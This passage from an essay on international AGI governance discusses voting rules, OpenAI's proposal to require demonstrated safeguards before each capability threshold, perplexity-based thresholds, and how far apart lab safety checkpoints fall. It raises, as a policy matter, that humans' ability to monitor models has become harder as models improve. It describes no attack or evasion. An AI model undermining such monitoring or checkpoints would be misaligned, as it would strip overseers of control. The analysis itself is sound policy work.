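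The United States would be unlikely to accept this. Half of the computing power would be on American soil, so an American government that lost the vote might keep running the data centres there. Caron's proposal for the Security Council, a supermajority vote with no veto, is a more realistic model. It would let the dominant member vote but not decide the outcome alone. In Forethought's plan, that would mean counting governments instead of shares in the renewal vote.

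### Proof before each capability threshold

These designs all use fixed dates, but AI may not progress on a predictable schedule. Forethought's series also describes a convention that would meet when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month while governments drafted treaties. Intelsat's members took 27 months to agree on permanent terms, so a month would probably be long enough only for a temporary agreement.

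OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 also ties decisions to capability. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, developers would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place". According to A News, the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

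The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer may not proceed, so permission for the next step works like a default-expire rule. But the developer can keep running its existing models by default, because nothing in the proposal requires it to justify them. A developer that had already become too powerful could therefore stay at its current level indefinitely.

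OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the actual next word a one-in-ten chance would score 10. OpenAI believes the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the models do, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

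According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the measure's scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore become more capable without reaching the next threshold. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. OpenAI expects applying the standards to require some judgement. Whoever exercises that judgement would have much of the power that a renewal vote gives to members.

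Hastings-Woodhouse fills some of these gaps in her proposal for a government project. The developer would have to make an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could approve or refuse the training of new models. A separate team with no responsibility for reducing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

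The spacing of the checkpoints would matter as much as the test. As of 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required new evaluations each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. Effective computing power includes better algorithms as well as more chips. A hundredfold increase would trigger six checks under OpenAI's framework, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

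An exclusive AGI developer could adopt OpenAI's rule more easily than competing laboratories can. If it failed to show sufficient safeguards, it would stop, and no company in a member country would overtake it because the bans would stay in force. But the members would have no rival laboratories' results to compare with the developer's. They would need inspectors who could run the tests themselves, and a treaty clause keeping a threshold closed until those inspectors have reported.
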